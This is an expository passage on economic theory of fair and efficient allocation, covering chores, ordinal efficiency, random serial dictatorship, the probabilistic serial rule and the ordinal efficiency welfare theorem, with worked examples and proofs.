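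Proving that fair and efficient allocations exist took longer for chores, which everyone would rather avoid, than for goods. Maximising the product of utilities gives such an allocation of goods, but *Introspectively Envy-Free and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2025) cites a proof that no comparable welfare function works for chores. Mahara (2025), in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, instead searched the set of possible weights. For every list of weights, some optimal allocation gives at least one person a bundle of chores whose total price is no higher than anyone else's. The Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz lemma, which is related to fixed-point theorems, then implies that there is a single list of weights at which each person has such a bundle in some optimal allocation. These allocations may differ from person to person, so Mahara adds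 a step-by-step procedure that finds one allocation which is envy-free up to one chore. He keeps all the weights slightly above zero to ensure that the result is fractionally efficient.

Two later papers adapt this search to mixtures of goods and chores. *Introspectively Envy-Free and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna* uses it to get both fractional efficiency and a variant of envy-freeness up to one item. *Almost Envy-Freeness for Additive Mixed Manna with Entitlements* (2026) applies it to people with unequal claims in a standardised version of the problem, using a formula that makes every weight positive.

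The search can't always succeed under the usual definition of envy-freeness up to one item. Mackenzie and Suzuki construct a case with three people and four items, a mixture of goods and chores, in which no allocation is both envy-free up to one item and fractionally efficient. Small changes to the values don't remove the conflict. They find another case with two people and only goods, where utilities aren't additive because each person can use only certain combinations of items. In both cases, some allocation is envy-free up to one item and Pareto efficient but, like (3, 3), doesn't maximise any weighted total with positive weights.

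## What is ordinal efficiency, and when does a lottery fail it?

A planner needs everyone's utilities to test an allocation with weights, but when she assigns rooms to students she usually has only their rankings. She can tell from a ranking which of two lotteries a student prefers only in some cases. Those cases are enough to show that, under some widely used lotteries, some people's chances could be improved without worsening anyone else's. We assume for now that each person gets exactly one object and that nobody is indifferent between two objects.

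### Stochastic dominance

Suppose Ada ranks three objects a, b, c and can have either of two lotteries.

| | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c | Chance of a or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery P | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Lottery Q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

P gives her a higher chance of getting her favourite object and of getting one of her top two. Her chance of b alone is lower, but that doesn't make P worse for her, because the lost chance has gone to a. One lottery *stochastically dominates* another for a person if, for every k, it gives her at least as high a chance of getting one of her top k objects. If the chance is higher for some k, the lottery is strictly better for her by this test.

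Ada would choose P whatever her utilities, as long as they fit her ranking. To see why, let $v_1>v_2>\dots>v_n$ be a person's values for the objects in the order she ranks them, and let $P_k$ be her chance of getting one of her top k. Her expected utility is

$$v_n+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(v_k-v_{k+1})\,P_k.$$

She is sure of at least $v_n$, the value of her last choice. Getting anything better adds the step from $v_n$ to $v_{n-1}$, and so on up to her favourite. Every step is positive, so raising any $P_k$ raises her expected value. If Ada's values are 10, 4 and 0, P is worth 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.7 = 5.8 to her and Q is worth 6 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.2.

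The converse also holds. Suppose that for some k, Q gives her a higher chance of a top-k object than P does. If her utilities are very close to 1 for her top k objects and very close to 0 for the others, with tiny differences to preserve the ranking, her expected utility is almost exactly her chance of a top-k object, so she prefers Q. One lottery therefore stochastically dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that fits the ranking.

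Comparing lotteries by stochastic dominance is convincing even if people don't maximise expected utility. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez say in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments* that it is hard to imagine any natural preference for a lottery over one that stochastically dominates it.

### The definition

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A New Solution to the Random Assignment Problem*, call a lottery *ordinally efficient* if no other lottery is at least as good by stochastic dominance for everyone and strictly better for someone. If a lottery fails this test, another lottery would raise somebody's expected utility and lower nobody's, and the planner can be sure of this without knowing anyone's utilities.

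An ordinally efficient lottery can still be inefficient given people's actual utilities, but it always maximizes total expected utility for at least one set of utilities that fits their rankings.

Many economists call ordinal efficiency "sd-efficiency", where sd stands for stochastic dominance. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) uses "ex-ante efficiency" for the same property, while other writers reserve that phrase for Pareto efficiency in expected utility at stated utilities. A reader who confuses the two properties will think some theorems contradict each other.

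### Random serial dictatorship

The best-known lottery for assigning objects is *random serial dictatorship*, also called random priority. The planner puts the people in a random order, with every order equally likely. The first person takes her favourite object, the next person takes her favourite among those left, and so on. Universities often assign housing this way, by giving each student a random time slot to choose a room.

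Nobody has a reason to lie about her ranking, since it affects only what she takes on her turn, and she can do no better than her favourite remaining object. Every possible outcome is also Pareto efficient. The first person gets her favourite object, so any Pareto improvement must leave it with her. The second person gets her favourite of the rest, so she must keep hers too, and so on down the order.

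Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that the lottery as a whole can nevertheless be inefficient. In their example, persons 1 and 2 rank four objects a, b, c, d, and persons 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. Whoever chooses first and second will take a and b between them, since everyone prefers both of these to c and d. Person 1's chances depend on her place in the order:

- If she is first, she gets a.
- If she is second, she gets b if person 2 went first, which has probability 1/3, and a otherwise.
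- If she is third, she gets c.
- If she is last, she gets d if person 2 went third, which again has probability 1/3, and c otherwise.

Each place has probability 1/4, so her chance of a is 1/4 × (1 + 2/3) = 5/12. The other chances follow in the same way.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2, random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Persons 3 and 4, random serial dictatorship | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
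| Persons 1 and 2, alternative | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Persons 3 and 4, alternative | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the alternative lottery, everyone has a one-half chance each of her first and third choices. Everyone's chance of her first choice rises from 5/12 to 6/12, her chance of one of her top two choices stays at 1/2, and her chance of avoiding her last choice rises from 11/12 to 1. So all four people are better off under any utilities that fit their rankings. If they value their choices at 4, 3, 2 and 1, each person's expected utility rises from 2 5/6 to 3.

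A lottery over efficient outcomes can still be wasteful. The simplest example is a coin toss between two of the possible orders. On heads the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, and on tails it is 3, 4, 1, 2.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | a | b | d | c |
| Tails | c | d | b | a |

Before the toss, person 2 in effect holds a ticket for b or d, and person 4 holds a ticket for a or c. Each prefers the other's ticket, so both gain if they swap. After the toss, one of them would refuse, because on heads the swap would move person 2 from b down to c, and on tails it would move person 4 from a down to d. Each outcome is therefore efficient, but neither person knows beforehand which of them would refuse.

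### The cycle test

We can check a lottery for such trades by drawing a point for each object and an arrow from o to o′ whenever someone prefers o to o′ and has a positive chance of o′. That person would trade some of her chance of o′ for an equal chance of o. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that a lottery is ordinally efficient exactly when the arrows contain no cycle, meaning no path along them leads back to its starting point.

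Suppose first that there is a cycle $o_1\to o_2\to\dots\to o_K\to o_1$ through different objects. For each arrow $o_k\to o_{k+1}$ (counting $o_{K+1}$ as $o_1$), some person $i_k$ prefers $o_k$ to $o_{k+1}$ and has a positive chance of $o_{k+1}$. Let δ be the smallest of these K chances, and let each $i_k$ exchange δ of her chance of $o_{k+1}$ for an extra δ chance of $o_k$. Each person's chances still sum to one. Each object's chances do too, because the person before $i_k$ in the cycle gives up the δ of $o_k$ that $i_k$ receives. No chance falls below zero. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the new table therefore describes a real lottery. Everyone in the cycle has moved some chance to an object she prefers, so the new lottery dominates the old one.

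For the other direction, suppose that lottery Q dominates lottery P. Some person's chances differ between the two, so she has a higher chance of some object o under Q than under P. Q also gives her at least as high a chance of getting an object she ranks above o, so her chance of some object o′ that she ranks below o must be lower under Q. Her chance of o′ under P is therefore positive, and there is an arrow from o to o′.

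The chances of o′ sum to one under both lotteries, so someone else must have a higher chance of o′ under Q. The same reasoning applied to her gives an arrow from o′ to another object, and we can repeat this step indefinitely. Because there are finitely many objects, the arrows must eventually return to one already visited, forming a cycle.

In the four-person example, person 1 prefers a to b and has a 1/12 chance of b, so there is an arrow from a to b. Person 3 prefers b to a and has a 1/12 chance of a, so there is also an arrow from b to a, which completes a cycle. Objects c and d form another cycle. Person 1 can give person 3 a 1/12 chance of b for a 1/12 chance of a, and persons 2 and 4 can make the same trade. If each pair then trades d for c in the same way, the result is the alternative lottery. Its only arrows run from a and b to c and d, so it has no cycle.

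These trades resemble the trading cycles for divisible items, but identifying them doesn't require knowing anyone's utilities. Each person's chances must sum to one, so the traders exchange equal amounts of probability. Anyone who trades a chance of one item for an equal chance of an item they prefer gains, however strong the preference.

The arrows depend only on which chances are positive. A one-in-a-million chance of a less-preferred object creates the same arrow as a chance of one half, so the test shows whether a lottery is wasteful but not how wasteful it is.

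### The probabilistic serial rule

Bogomolnaia and Moulin also proposed the *probabilistic serial rule*, a procedure that always passes the cycle test. It treats each object as a loaf of bread and has everyone eat at one loaf per minute.

1. Each person starts eating her favourite object.
2. When an object is finished, everyone who was eating it moves to her favourite among those that are left.
3. After one minute everything is gone, and the share of each object that a person has eaten is her chance of getting it.

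Everyone has then eaten exactly one loaf's worth, so the shares form a valid table of chances, and the planner finds a lottery that produces them. In the four-person example, persons 1 and 2 eat a while persons 3 and 4 eat b, and both objects run out after half a minute. Persons 1 and 2 then eat c and persons 3 and 4 eat d until the end, which gives the alternative lottery.

Objects can run out at different times. Suppose three people divide a, b and c. Persons 1 and 2 rank them a, b, c, while person 3 ranks them b, c, a. Persons 1 and 2 finish a at half a minute, when person 3 has eaten half of b. All three then share the other half of b, which lasts another sixth of a minute, and they share c for the remaining third of a minute. Persons 1 and 2 each end up with chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 of getting a, b and c respectively, and person 3 with chances of 0, 2/3 and 1/3.

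To see why the rule leaves no cycle, suppose there is an arrow from o to o′. Then somebody who prefers o to o′ ate some of o′. She would have done so only after o had run out, so o ran out before o′. If the arrows formed a cycle, each object in it would have run out before the next, and so before itself, which is impossible.

This argument doesn't depend on how fast people eat, so the planner can let speeds vary between people and over time. The result is still ordinally efficient, provided each person eats one loaf's worth in total. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that every ordinally efficient lottery arises from some choice of speeds. If a lottery has no cycle, we can list the objects so that every arrow points down the list. We then split the minute into as many equal intervals as there are objects, and in each interval people eat only the next object on the list, each at the speed that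 gives her the share she has in the lottery. Nobody eats an object while one she prefers is still available, because that would create an arrow pointing up the list.

### Incentives and ties

Unlike random serial dictatorship, the probabilistic serial rule can reward a lie. In the three-person example, suppose person 1 claims to rank the objects b, a, c. She and person 3 finish b in half a minute, while person 2 eats half of a. Persons 1 and 2 then share the rest of a, and person 1 ends up with a 1/4 chance of a, 1/2 of b and 1/4 of c. The lie halves her chance of a but raises her chance of getting a or b from 2/3 to 3/4. If she values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0, her expected utility rises from 6.5 to 7. The same lie would hurt someone who cared mainly about a. When nobody is indifferent between objects, no lie can give a person a lottery that strictly dominates her truthful one.

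Mennle and Seuken (2016), in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*, restate a theorem of Bogomolnaia and Moulin. With four or more people, no rule is ordinally efficient, gives equal chances to people with the same ranking, and always makes truth-telling at least as good by stochastic dominance as any lie. A rule can have any two of these properties. Random serial dictatorship lacks only ordinal efficiency, the probabilistic serial rule lacks only full protection against lies, and choosing in a fixed order lacks only equal treatment.

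Mennle and Seuken show that a condition weaker than truthfulness already causes the conflict. It requires only that when a person reverses two neighbouring objects in her ranking, her chances of getting each object above or below the pair stay the same. Under the probabilistic serial rule, her chances of the higher objects do stay the same, because nothing changes until she reaches the pair, but her chances of the lower objects can change. When person 1 reversed a and b, her chance of c fell from 1/3 to 1/4.

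Ties make the rule harder to define, because someone who likes a and b equally could eat either. Katta and Sethuraman (2004), in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, extend the rule to ties by treating eating as a flow through a network, from people to all their favourite remaining objects. The procedure finds when some group must have used up all its favourites, however its members divide their eating among them. It then divides those objects among the group and continues with those that remain.

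In their example, person 1 likes a and b equally and puts c last, person 2 ranks the objects a, b, c, and person 3 ranks them a, c, b. The procedure sends person 1 to b because she likes it as much as a, and the others want a. She ends up with a 3/4 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of c.

The cycle test still works with a small change. An arrow from o to o′ now requires only that someone who has a chance of o′ likes o at least as much, and a cycle shows that the lottery is ordinally inefficient if at least one of its arrows comes from a strict preference.

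Ties strengthen the incentive to lie. If person 1 pretends to prefer a to b, her chances of a, b and c become 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, so her chance of an object she likes rises from 3/4 to 5/6. She gains at any utilities that fit her true ranking. Katta and Sethuraman prove that any rule that is ordinally efficient and leaves nobody envying another person's chances must produce exactly these results for her true and false reports. So when ties are possible, every such rule sometimes rewards such a lie.

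### Why ex post efficiency isn't enough

Every ordinally efficient lottery is also ex post efficient. If one of its possible outcomes were inefficient, the planner could replace only that outcome with one that Pareto dominates it, and the new lottery would stochastically dominate the old one. The converse is false, because random serial dictatorship in the four-person example is ex post efficient but not ordinally efficient.

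Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez looked for the reason that lotteries over efficient outcomes can fail. They noticed that a lottery over efficient outcomes can have the same table of chances as a lottery over inefficient ones. The coin toss between the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 1, 2 gives each person the same chances as this toss:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | a | d | b | c |
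| Tails | c | b | d | a |

Both of these outcomes are inefficient because persons 2 and 4 would want to swap objects. Anyone who cares only about her own chances should regard the two tosses as equivalent, so the original toss was also flawed.

That explains some failures but not all of them. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez also give a five-person example in which the lottery is a coin toss between two efficient assignments. No other lottery produces the same table of chances, yet the coin toss still fails ordinal efficiency.

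| Person | Ranking | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c, a, b, d, e | a | c |
| 2 | a, b, e, c, d | e | b |
| 3 | b, c, e, a, d | c | e |
| 4 | a, d, b, c, e | d | a |
| 5 | b, d, a, c, e | b | d |

Person 1 would trade her half-chance of a for a half-chance of c, person 2 would trade her half-chance of b for one of a, and person 3 would trade her half-chance of c for one of b. All three could gain by trading these chances before the toss, but they can't make the trade afterwards, because person 2 holds b only on tails, while persons 1 and 3 hold a and c only on heads.

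Suppose the planner improves the outcomes one at a time anyway. On heads she gives person 1 c and person 3 b, and on tails she gives person 2 a. Nobody is worse off in either outcome, but the plan is impossible, because b now goes to two people on heads and a to two people on tails. But across both outcomes she hands out every object exactly twice, so she can rearrange the plan into two possible assignments that give each person the same two objects, perhaps in a different order. For example, persons 1 to 5 could receive c, a, e, d, b on heads and c, e, b, a, d on tails.

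Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez say that one set of assignments *dominates* another if it can be made by improving the assignments in the other, even to impossible ones, and then rearranging who gets what across them. They prove that a lottery is ordinally efficient if and only if no set of its possible outcomes is dominated. Ex post efficiency requires this only of sets with a single outcome.

### How often the two differ

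With up to three people, a lottery is ordinally efficient exactly when it is ex post efficient. If all three rank the objects identically, every arrow follows the common ranking, so no lottery has a cycle. If two of them disagree about a pair of objects, an assignment that gives each the one she likes less is inefficient, so at most five of the six assignments are efficient. Echenique and colleagues prove that when three people have at most five efficient outcomes, every lottery over them is ordinally efficient.

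They also show that, in any problem where a group uses a lottery to choose an outcome, the two standards agree for given rankings exactly when an even mixture of two ordinally efficient lotteries is always ordinally efficient. Tossing a coin between two such lotteries can create waste that neither had, even though it seems a fair compromise between people who favour different ones. The toss between the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 1, 2 created such waste, although each order on its own yields an efficient assignment for certain.

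It is also enough to check a single lottery, the one that gives every efficient outcome the same probability. The computing time grows moderately with the number of outcomes, but ten people already have 3,628,800 possible assignments.

*Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship* (Manea, 2009) shows that, for assignments, random serial dictatorship is ordinally efficient if and only if every ex post efficient lottery is. Every efficient assignment results from some choosing order, so random serial dictatorship gives each agent a positive chance of every object they could receive under any ex post efficient lottery. It therefore has every arrow that those lotteries have, so none of them can have a cycle if it has none.

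Manea then proves that, if every combination of rankings is equally likely, the probability that random serial dictatorship is ordinally efficient tends to zero as the numbers of people and objects grow. Call an object special if, in every efficient assignment, it goes to someone who ranks it first. If an object isn't special, somebody has a chance of getting it while preferring another object, so an arrow points to it. If no object is special, every object has an arrow pointing to it, and following the arrows backwards must eventually complete a cycle. Special objects are rare in large problems because many people will rank any given object near the top but not first, and one of them will get it under some order.

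The conclusion still holds if some objects are more popular than others, as long as the ratio of the highest popularity to the lowest stays bounded. It doesn't hold if everyone has the same ranking, because then there are no cycles. School places are a different case, since each school has many identical seats. Manea studies a fixed number m of schools with equal numbers of seats, where each school is s times as popular as the next. As the number of students grows, the probability that random serial dictatorship is ordinally efficient tends to 0 if s is at most m − 2 and to 1 if s is above m − 1. With ten schools and many students, it is almost always ordinally inefficient unless each school is more than eight times as popular as the next, which is unlikely in practice.

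A lottery can fail ordinal efficiency without wasting much. If the number of seats at each school matches its popularity, the share of students who get their first choice under random serial dictatorship approaches 100%, but the probability that the lottery is ordinally efficient tends to zero. Che and Kojima found in 2008 that the chances under random serial dictatorship and the probabilistic serial rule converge as the number of copies of each object grows, so the waste shrinks. That result doesn't cover student housing, where there may be hundreds of different rooms, with only one of each.

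Manea also cites Pathak (2008), who compared the two rules using data on student placement in New York City's public schools. Judged by stochastic dominance, about 50% of the students were better off under the probabilistic serial rule and about 6% under random serial dictatorship. For the rest, their rankings weren't enough to tell which lottery was better. A city that switched to the probabilistic serial rule could therefore make some students worse off, because the rule doesn't always choose a lottery that dominates random serial dictatorship.

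## Why is an ordinally efficient lottery also a utilitarian optimum for some utilities?

The cycle test uses only people's rankings, while a planner who adds up utilities needs a number from every person for every object. According to the *ordinal efficiency welfare theorem*, a lottery is ordinally efficient if and only if it maximizes total expected utility for some utilities that fit the rankings. Utilities fit a person's ranking if her number for one object is higher than for another exactly when she prefers it, and the two are equal when she is indifferent.

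In 2001, Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved the easier direction, that a lottery is ordinally efficient if it is a utilitarian optimum for some utilities consistent with people's rankings, and conjectured the converse. McLennan (2002), in *Ordinal efficiency and the polyhedral separating hyperplane theorem*, proved the conjecture, in one version with a new theorem about polyhedra. Manea's *A constructive proof of the ordinal efficiency welfare theorem* (2008) proves it in six pages without geometry. Carroll then extended the result from assignments to any finite set of outcomes, and to planners who know something other than rankings.

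Unlike Negishi's result, the theorem has no weights. We can include any weight in a person's utilities, because multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change her ranking. For the same reason, a lottery is ordinally efficient exactly when it is ex ante efficient at some utilities that fit people's rankings.

### The easy half

If a lottery P has the greatest total expected utility at some utilities that fit people's rankings, then P is ordinally efficient. Suppose another lottery Q were at least as good by stochastic dominance for everyone and better for someone. At those utilities, Q would give nobody a lower expected utility and somebody a higher one. This is impossible because a lottery with the greatest total is ex ante efficient.

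The argument also shows that a lottery with a cycle is not a utilitarian optimum for any utilities. In the four-person example, if everyone values her choices, from first to last, at 10, 9, 8 and 0, random serial dictatorship gives each person an expected utility of 8.25, while the probabilistic serial lottery gives each person 9.

The other half is harder because one list of utilities has to work against every rival at once. Suppose nothing dominates P. Then for any rival Q, somebody has a higher chance of getting one of her top k objects under P than under Q, for some k. We can choose utilities for her that make her prefer P to Q, and scale them up until her preference outweighs everyone else's. But another rival may need different utilities, perhaps with a different person's preference scaled up, so it isn't obvious that any single list works against all of them.

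### Building the utilities from prices

When nobody is indifferent between two objects, we can write the utilities down directly. *A New Ex-Ante Efficiency Criterion and Implications for the Probabilistic Serial Mechanism* (Doğan, Doğan and Yıldız, 2016) restates Manea's construction for doing this. An arrow runs from o to o′ if somebody who has a chance of o′ prefers o to o′, and an ordinally efficient lottery has no cycle of arrows.

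1. Give each object a price, equal to the number of objects on the longest path of arrows that starts there. An object with no arrow leaving it has a price of 1.
2. If a person has a chance of an object, set her utility for it equal to its price.
3. If she has no chance of an object, find the best object below it in her ranking that she does have a chance of. Set her utility for the first object above the price of the second, but by less than 1. If there is no such lower object, set her utility below 1. When several objects fall into the same gap, space them out in her order.

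The prices are finite because the arrows have no cycle. They also fall by at least 1 along every arrow, because if an arrow runs from o to o′, putting o in front of the longest path from o′ gives a path from o with one more object.

We need to check that each person's utilities fit her ranking. Suppose she has a chance of both a and b and prefers a. Then there is an arrow from a to b, so a has the higher price and she has the higher utility for it. Objects she has no chance of don't change this order. The utility of each is less than 1 above that of the next object down that she might receive, while any better object she might receive is at least 1 above that same lower object.

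No one's utility for an object exceeds its price. If she has a chance of getting the object, the two are equal. If she has no chance of it but has a chance of some object b that she ranks lower, there is an arrow from the object to b. Its price is therefore at least 1 above b's price, while her utility for it is less than 1 above b's price. If she has no chance of the object or of any object she ranks lower, her utility for it is below 1, and every price is at least 1.

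Write v(a) for the price of object a, and let Q be any lottery, with $q_{ia}$ as person i's chance of a. Then

$$\sum_i\sum_a q_{ia}\,u_i(a)\ \le\ \sum_i\sum_a q_{ia}\,v(a)\ =\ \sum_a v(a).$$

The last step holds because each object's chances sum to one. So no lottery can have a total expected utility greater than the sum of the prices. The original lottery P reaches that sum because it gives a person a chance at an object only if they value it at exactly the object's price. P is therefore a utilitarian optimum.

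(Doğan and colleagues describe the price as the length of the *shortest* chain from an object, which must be a slip. If arrows run from a to b, from b to c and directly from a to c, the shortest chains from a and b have the same length, so the price wouldn't fall from a to b.)

In the four-person example, the probabilistic serial lottery gives each person a 1/2 chance of her first choice and a 1/2 chance of her third. All its arrows run from a and b to c and d, so a and b each have a price of 2, and c and d each have a price of 1.

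| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility to persons 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to persons 3 and 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Everyone values her choices at 2, 1.5, 1 and 0 down her ranking. The 1.5 could be any number between 1 and 2, and the 0 any number below 1. No lottery can total more than 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. The probabilistic serial lottery reaches 6, since each person expects 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5. Under random serial dictatorship each person expects

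$$\tfrac{5}{12}\times 2+\tfrac{1}{12}\times 1.5+\tfrac{5}{12}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{12}\times 0=1.375,$$

so the total is 5.5. The prices also locate the missing half point. Each person has a 1/12 chance of her second choice, which she values at 0.5 below its price, and a 1/12 chance of her last choice, which she values at 1 below its price. That costs 1/8 of a point per person.

With ties, arrows can also come from indifference, and several objects may form a cycle made up only of these arrows. We give all the objects in such a cycle the same price and let prices fall from one group to the next. In Katta and Sethuraman's example, where person 1 likes a and b equally, their procedure gives person 1 chances of 3/4 of b and 1/4 of c, person 2 chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of a, b and c, and person 3 a 1/2 chance each of a and c. The prices of a, b and c are 3, 2 and 1. Person 1 values b at its price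 of 2, so she must also value a at 2, which is allowed because it is below a's price. The expected utilities add up to 1.75 + 2.25 + 2 = 6, the sum of the prices.

### Lotteries with fewer possible outcomes

The proof uses only the fact that every object a person might receive is one she values at its price. So any other lottery that gives each person chances of only those same objects also has the greatest total utility. In the four-person example, person 1 could have a 90% chance of a and a 10% chance of c, and person 2 the reverse, and total utility would still be 6. If a lottery is ordinally efficient, so is any lottery that can produce only outcomes the first can produce.

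Removing possible outcomes from an ordinally efficient lottery can only add to the utilities for which it is optimal. Doğan and colleagues prove that, when rankings are strict, an ordinally efficient lottery A is optimal for all the utilities consistent with the rankings for which another, B, is optimal, and for some others, exactly when the person-good pairs with a positive chance under A are a proper subset of those under B. They apply this result to the case of three people.

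| Person and ranking | Chances of a, b, c under the probabilistic serial rule | Chances of a, b, c under an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a, b, c | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 2: a, c, b | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 3: b, c, a | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

Suppose person 1 values their first, second and third choices at 3, 2 and 1, person 2 at 3, 1 and 0, and person 3 at 2, 1 and 0. Both lotteries then give a total expected utility of 6, the maximum. If person 1's value for c falls from 1 to 0, the alternative still gives 6, but the probabilistic serial lottery gives only 5.75, because person 1 has a 1/4 chance of c.

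Nobody in the alternative lottery prefers someone else's chances to her own, so here the planner removes some randomness without making the lottery less fair by that standard. This isn't always possible. If everyone ranks the objects the same way, the only way to avoid envy is to give everyone an equal chance of getting each object, so every chance is positive.

### Certain outcomes

An assignment that happens for certain is a lottery with only one possible outcome. If it is Pareto efficient, it is also ordinally efficient. Suppose a lottery dominates it. Then the lottery is certain to give each person an object at least as good as her assigned one. Every possible outcome of the lottery is therefore at least as good for everyone as the assignment, and some outcome is better for someone, which contradicts Pareto efficiency. By the theorem, every Pareto-efficient assignment is thus a utilitarian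 optimum for some utilities that fit the rankings.

If the four people from the earlier example choose in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, they get a, b, d and c. The longest path of arrows is a → b → d → c, and the prices of these objects, in the order they were chosen, are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Person 1 values a at 4 and everything else below 1. Person 2 values b at 3 and a at, say, 3.5, but giving her a can't raise the total, since person 1 would lose more than 3 points. If the order is 3, 4, 1, 2 instead, the prices of b, a, c and d are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

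No utilities that fit everyone's preferences make both of these assignments optimal. If some did, a coin toss between the two would also be optimal, and therefore ordinally efficient. But it is not ordinally efficient, because persons 2 and 4 would both gain by trading their chances before the toss.

The theorem also covers problems in which people receive bundles, if the planner knows how they rank the bundles. Under their original scores, no weights make it optimal to give Alice x and George y and z. But if we replace each score with minus the halving penalty, their rankings of the bundles don't change and this allocation has the greatest total.

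The new utilities aren't additive, and they can't be if both people stay indifferent between x and the pair y and z. With additive utilities, the allocation is optimal only if Alice values x at least as much as George does and he values y and z each at least as much as she does. Since each of them values x at exactly the sum of y and z, they would have to value each good equally. That is impossible because Alice prefers y to z and George prefers z to y.

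### The shape of the efficient set

Echenique and colleagues give an example in which five people must jointly choose one of four outcomes and care only whether they approve of the one chosen.

| Outcome | Approved by |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 3, 4 |
| b | 2, 5 |
| c | 1, 5 |
| d | 2, 3 |

All four outcomes are Pareto efficient. We can picture the lotteries over them as points in a tetrahedron. Each corner is a lottery that picks one outcome for sure, and the points inside are lotteries that give every outcome some chance.

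For a utility that fits such preferences, only the amount $\lambda_i$ that person i gains from an outcome she approves of matters. The totals for a and b add up to $\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3+\lambda_4+\lambda_5$, which exceeds the sum of the totals for c and d by $\lambda_4$, so c and d can never both be optimal. But a, b and c tie for the greatest total if person 5 gains 2 and everyone else gains 1, and a, b and d tie if person 2 gains 2 and everyone else gains 1. The ordinally efficient lotteries are therefore exactly those that give zero probability to at least one of c and d, and they fill two of the tetrahedron's four faces.

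In general, for fixed utilities, every lottery over the outcomes with the greatest total utility is optimal. Geometrically, these lotteries form a *face* of the shape that contains all lotteries. A face may be a corner, an edge, a flat side or the whole shape. As the utilities vary, so does the optimal face, and the set of ordinally efficient lotteries is the union of all these faces. This is why a coin toss between two efficient lotteries can be inefficient. For example, the toss between c and d lies on an edge that belongs to neither of the two efficient sides.

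*Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions* (Aziz, Brandl and Brandt, 2015) shows, as a corollary of the welfare theorem, that the set of efficient lotteries is connected. A planner can therefore move gradually from any efficient lottery to any other without passing through an inefficient one. For instance, she can get from c to d by shifting all the probability from c to a and then from a to d.

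### The proof by linear programming

We can also get the utilities from a linear program, which handles ties and measures waste as well. Athanassoglou (2010), in *Ordinal efficiency under the lens of duality theory*, starts from a lottery P and looks for another lottery Q that raises people's chances as much as possible. Let $P_{ik}$ be person i's chance of one of her top k objects under P, and $Q_{ik}$ her chance under Q. The program is

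$$\max \sum_i\sum_k r_{ik}\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_{ik}=P_{ik}+r_{ik},\quad r_{ik}\ge 0,$$

where Q must also be a feasible table of chances. P is ordinally efficient exactly when the maximum is zero.

The dual program puts a price $x_{ik}$ on each of these constraints. Raising $r_{ik}$ by one unit adds 1 to the sum, so each price must be at least 1. Athanassoglou turns the prices into utilities by adding them up from the bottom of the ranking. If $a_k$ is person i's kth choice among n objects,

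$$u_i(a_k)=x_{ik}+x_{i,k+1}+\dots+x_{in}.$$

Her utility falls by $x_{ik}$ from her kth choice to the next, so the utilities fit her ranking. Her expected utility is the sum of these steps, with each $x_{ik}$ multiplied by her chance of getting one of her top k objects.

The dual program also assigns a number $y_i$ to each person and a number $z_a$ to each object, with $u_i(a)\le y_i+z_a$. Since each person gets one object and each object goes to one person, no lottery's total expected utility can exceed the sum of all the $y_i$ and $z_a$. If P is ordinally efficient, the dual's optimal value is zero, so P's total equals that sum. In Manea's construction, every $y_i$ is zero, so the bound is the sum of the object prices $z_a$.

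When P isn't efficient, the maximum measures how much it could be improved, which the cycle test can't do. Athanassoglou calls the negative of this maximum the *ordinal efficiency deficit*. In his example, three people rank three objects in the orders abc, bca and cab, and each person has a one-third chance of each object. If each got her favourite for certain, her chance of it would rise by 2/3 and her chance of a top-two object by 1/3, so the improvements sum to 3 for the group.

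For random serial dictatorship in the four-person example, the improvements sum to only 2/3. Total utility also falls short by 2/3 when everyone values her choices at 4, 3, 2 and 1, since the greatest total is 12 and random serial dictatorship yields 11 1/3. For any lottery P, the dual prices give fitting utilities at which no other lottery's total exceeds P's by more than the sum of its improvements. The program's solution Q is itself ordinally efficient, so a planner who runs the program on a wasteful lottery learns how wasteful it is and gets an ordinally efficient lottery to replace it.

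Echenique and colleagues use a similar method for any finite set of outcomes. They write down what the utilities must satisfy:

- If a person prefers outcome x to outcome y, her utility for x is at least 1 higher.
- If she is indifferent, the two are equal.
- The total is zero for each outcome that the lottery might produce, and no more than zero for any other.

By Farkas' lemma, either some utilities meet all these conditions or some weighted combination of the conditions is a contradiction. In the second case, shifting probability between outcomes according to the weights gives a dominating lottery. No lottery dominates an ordinally efficient one, so it always has such utilities.

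### When the planner knows more or less than rankings

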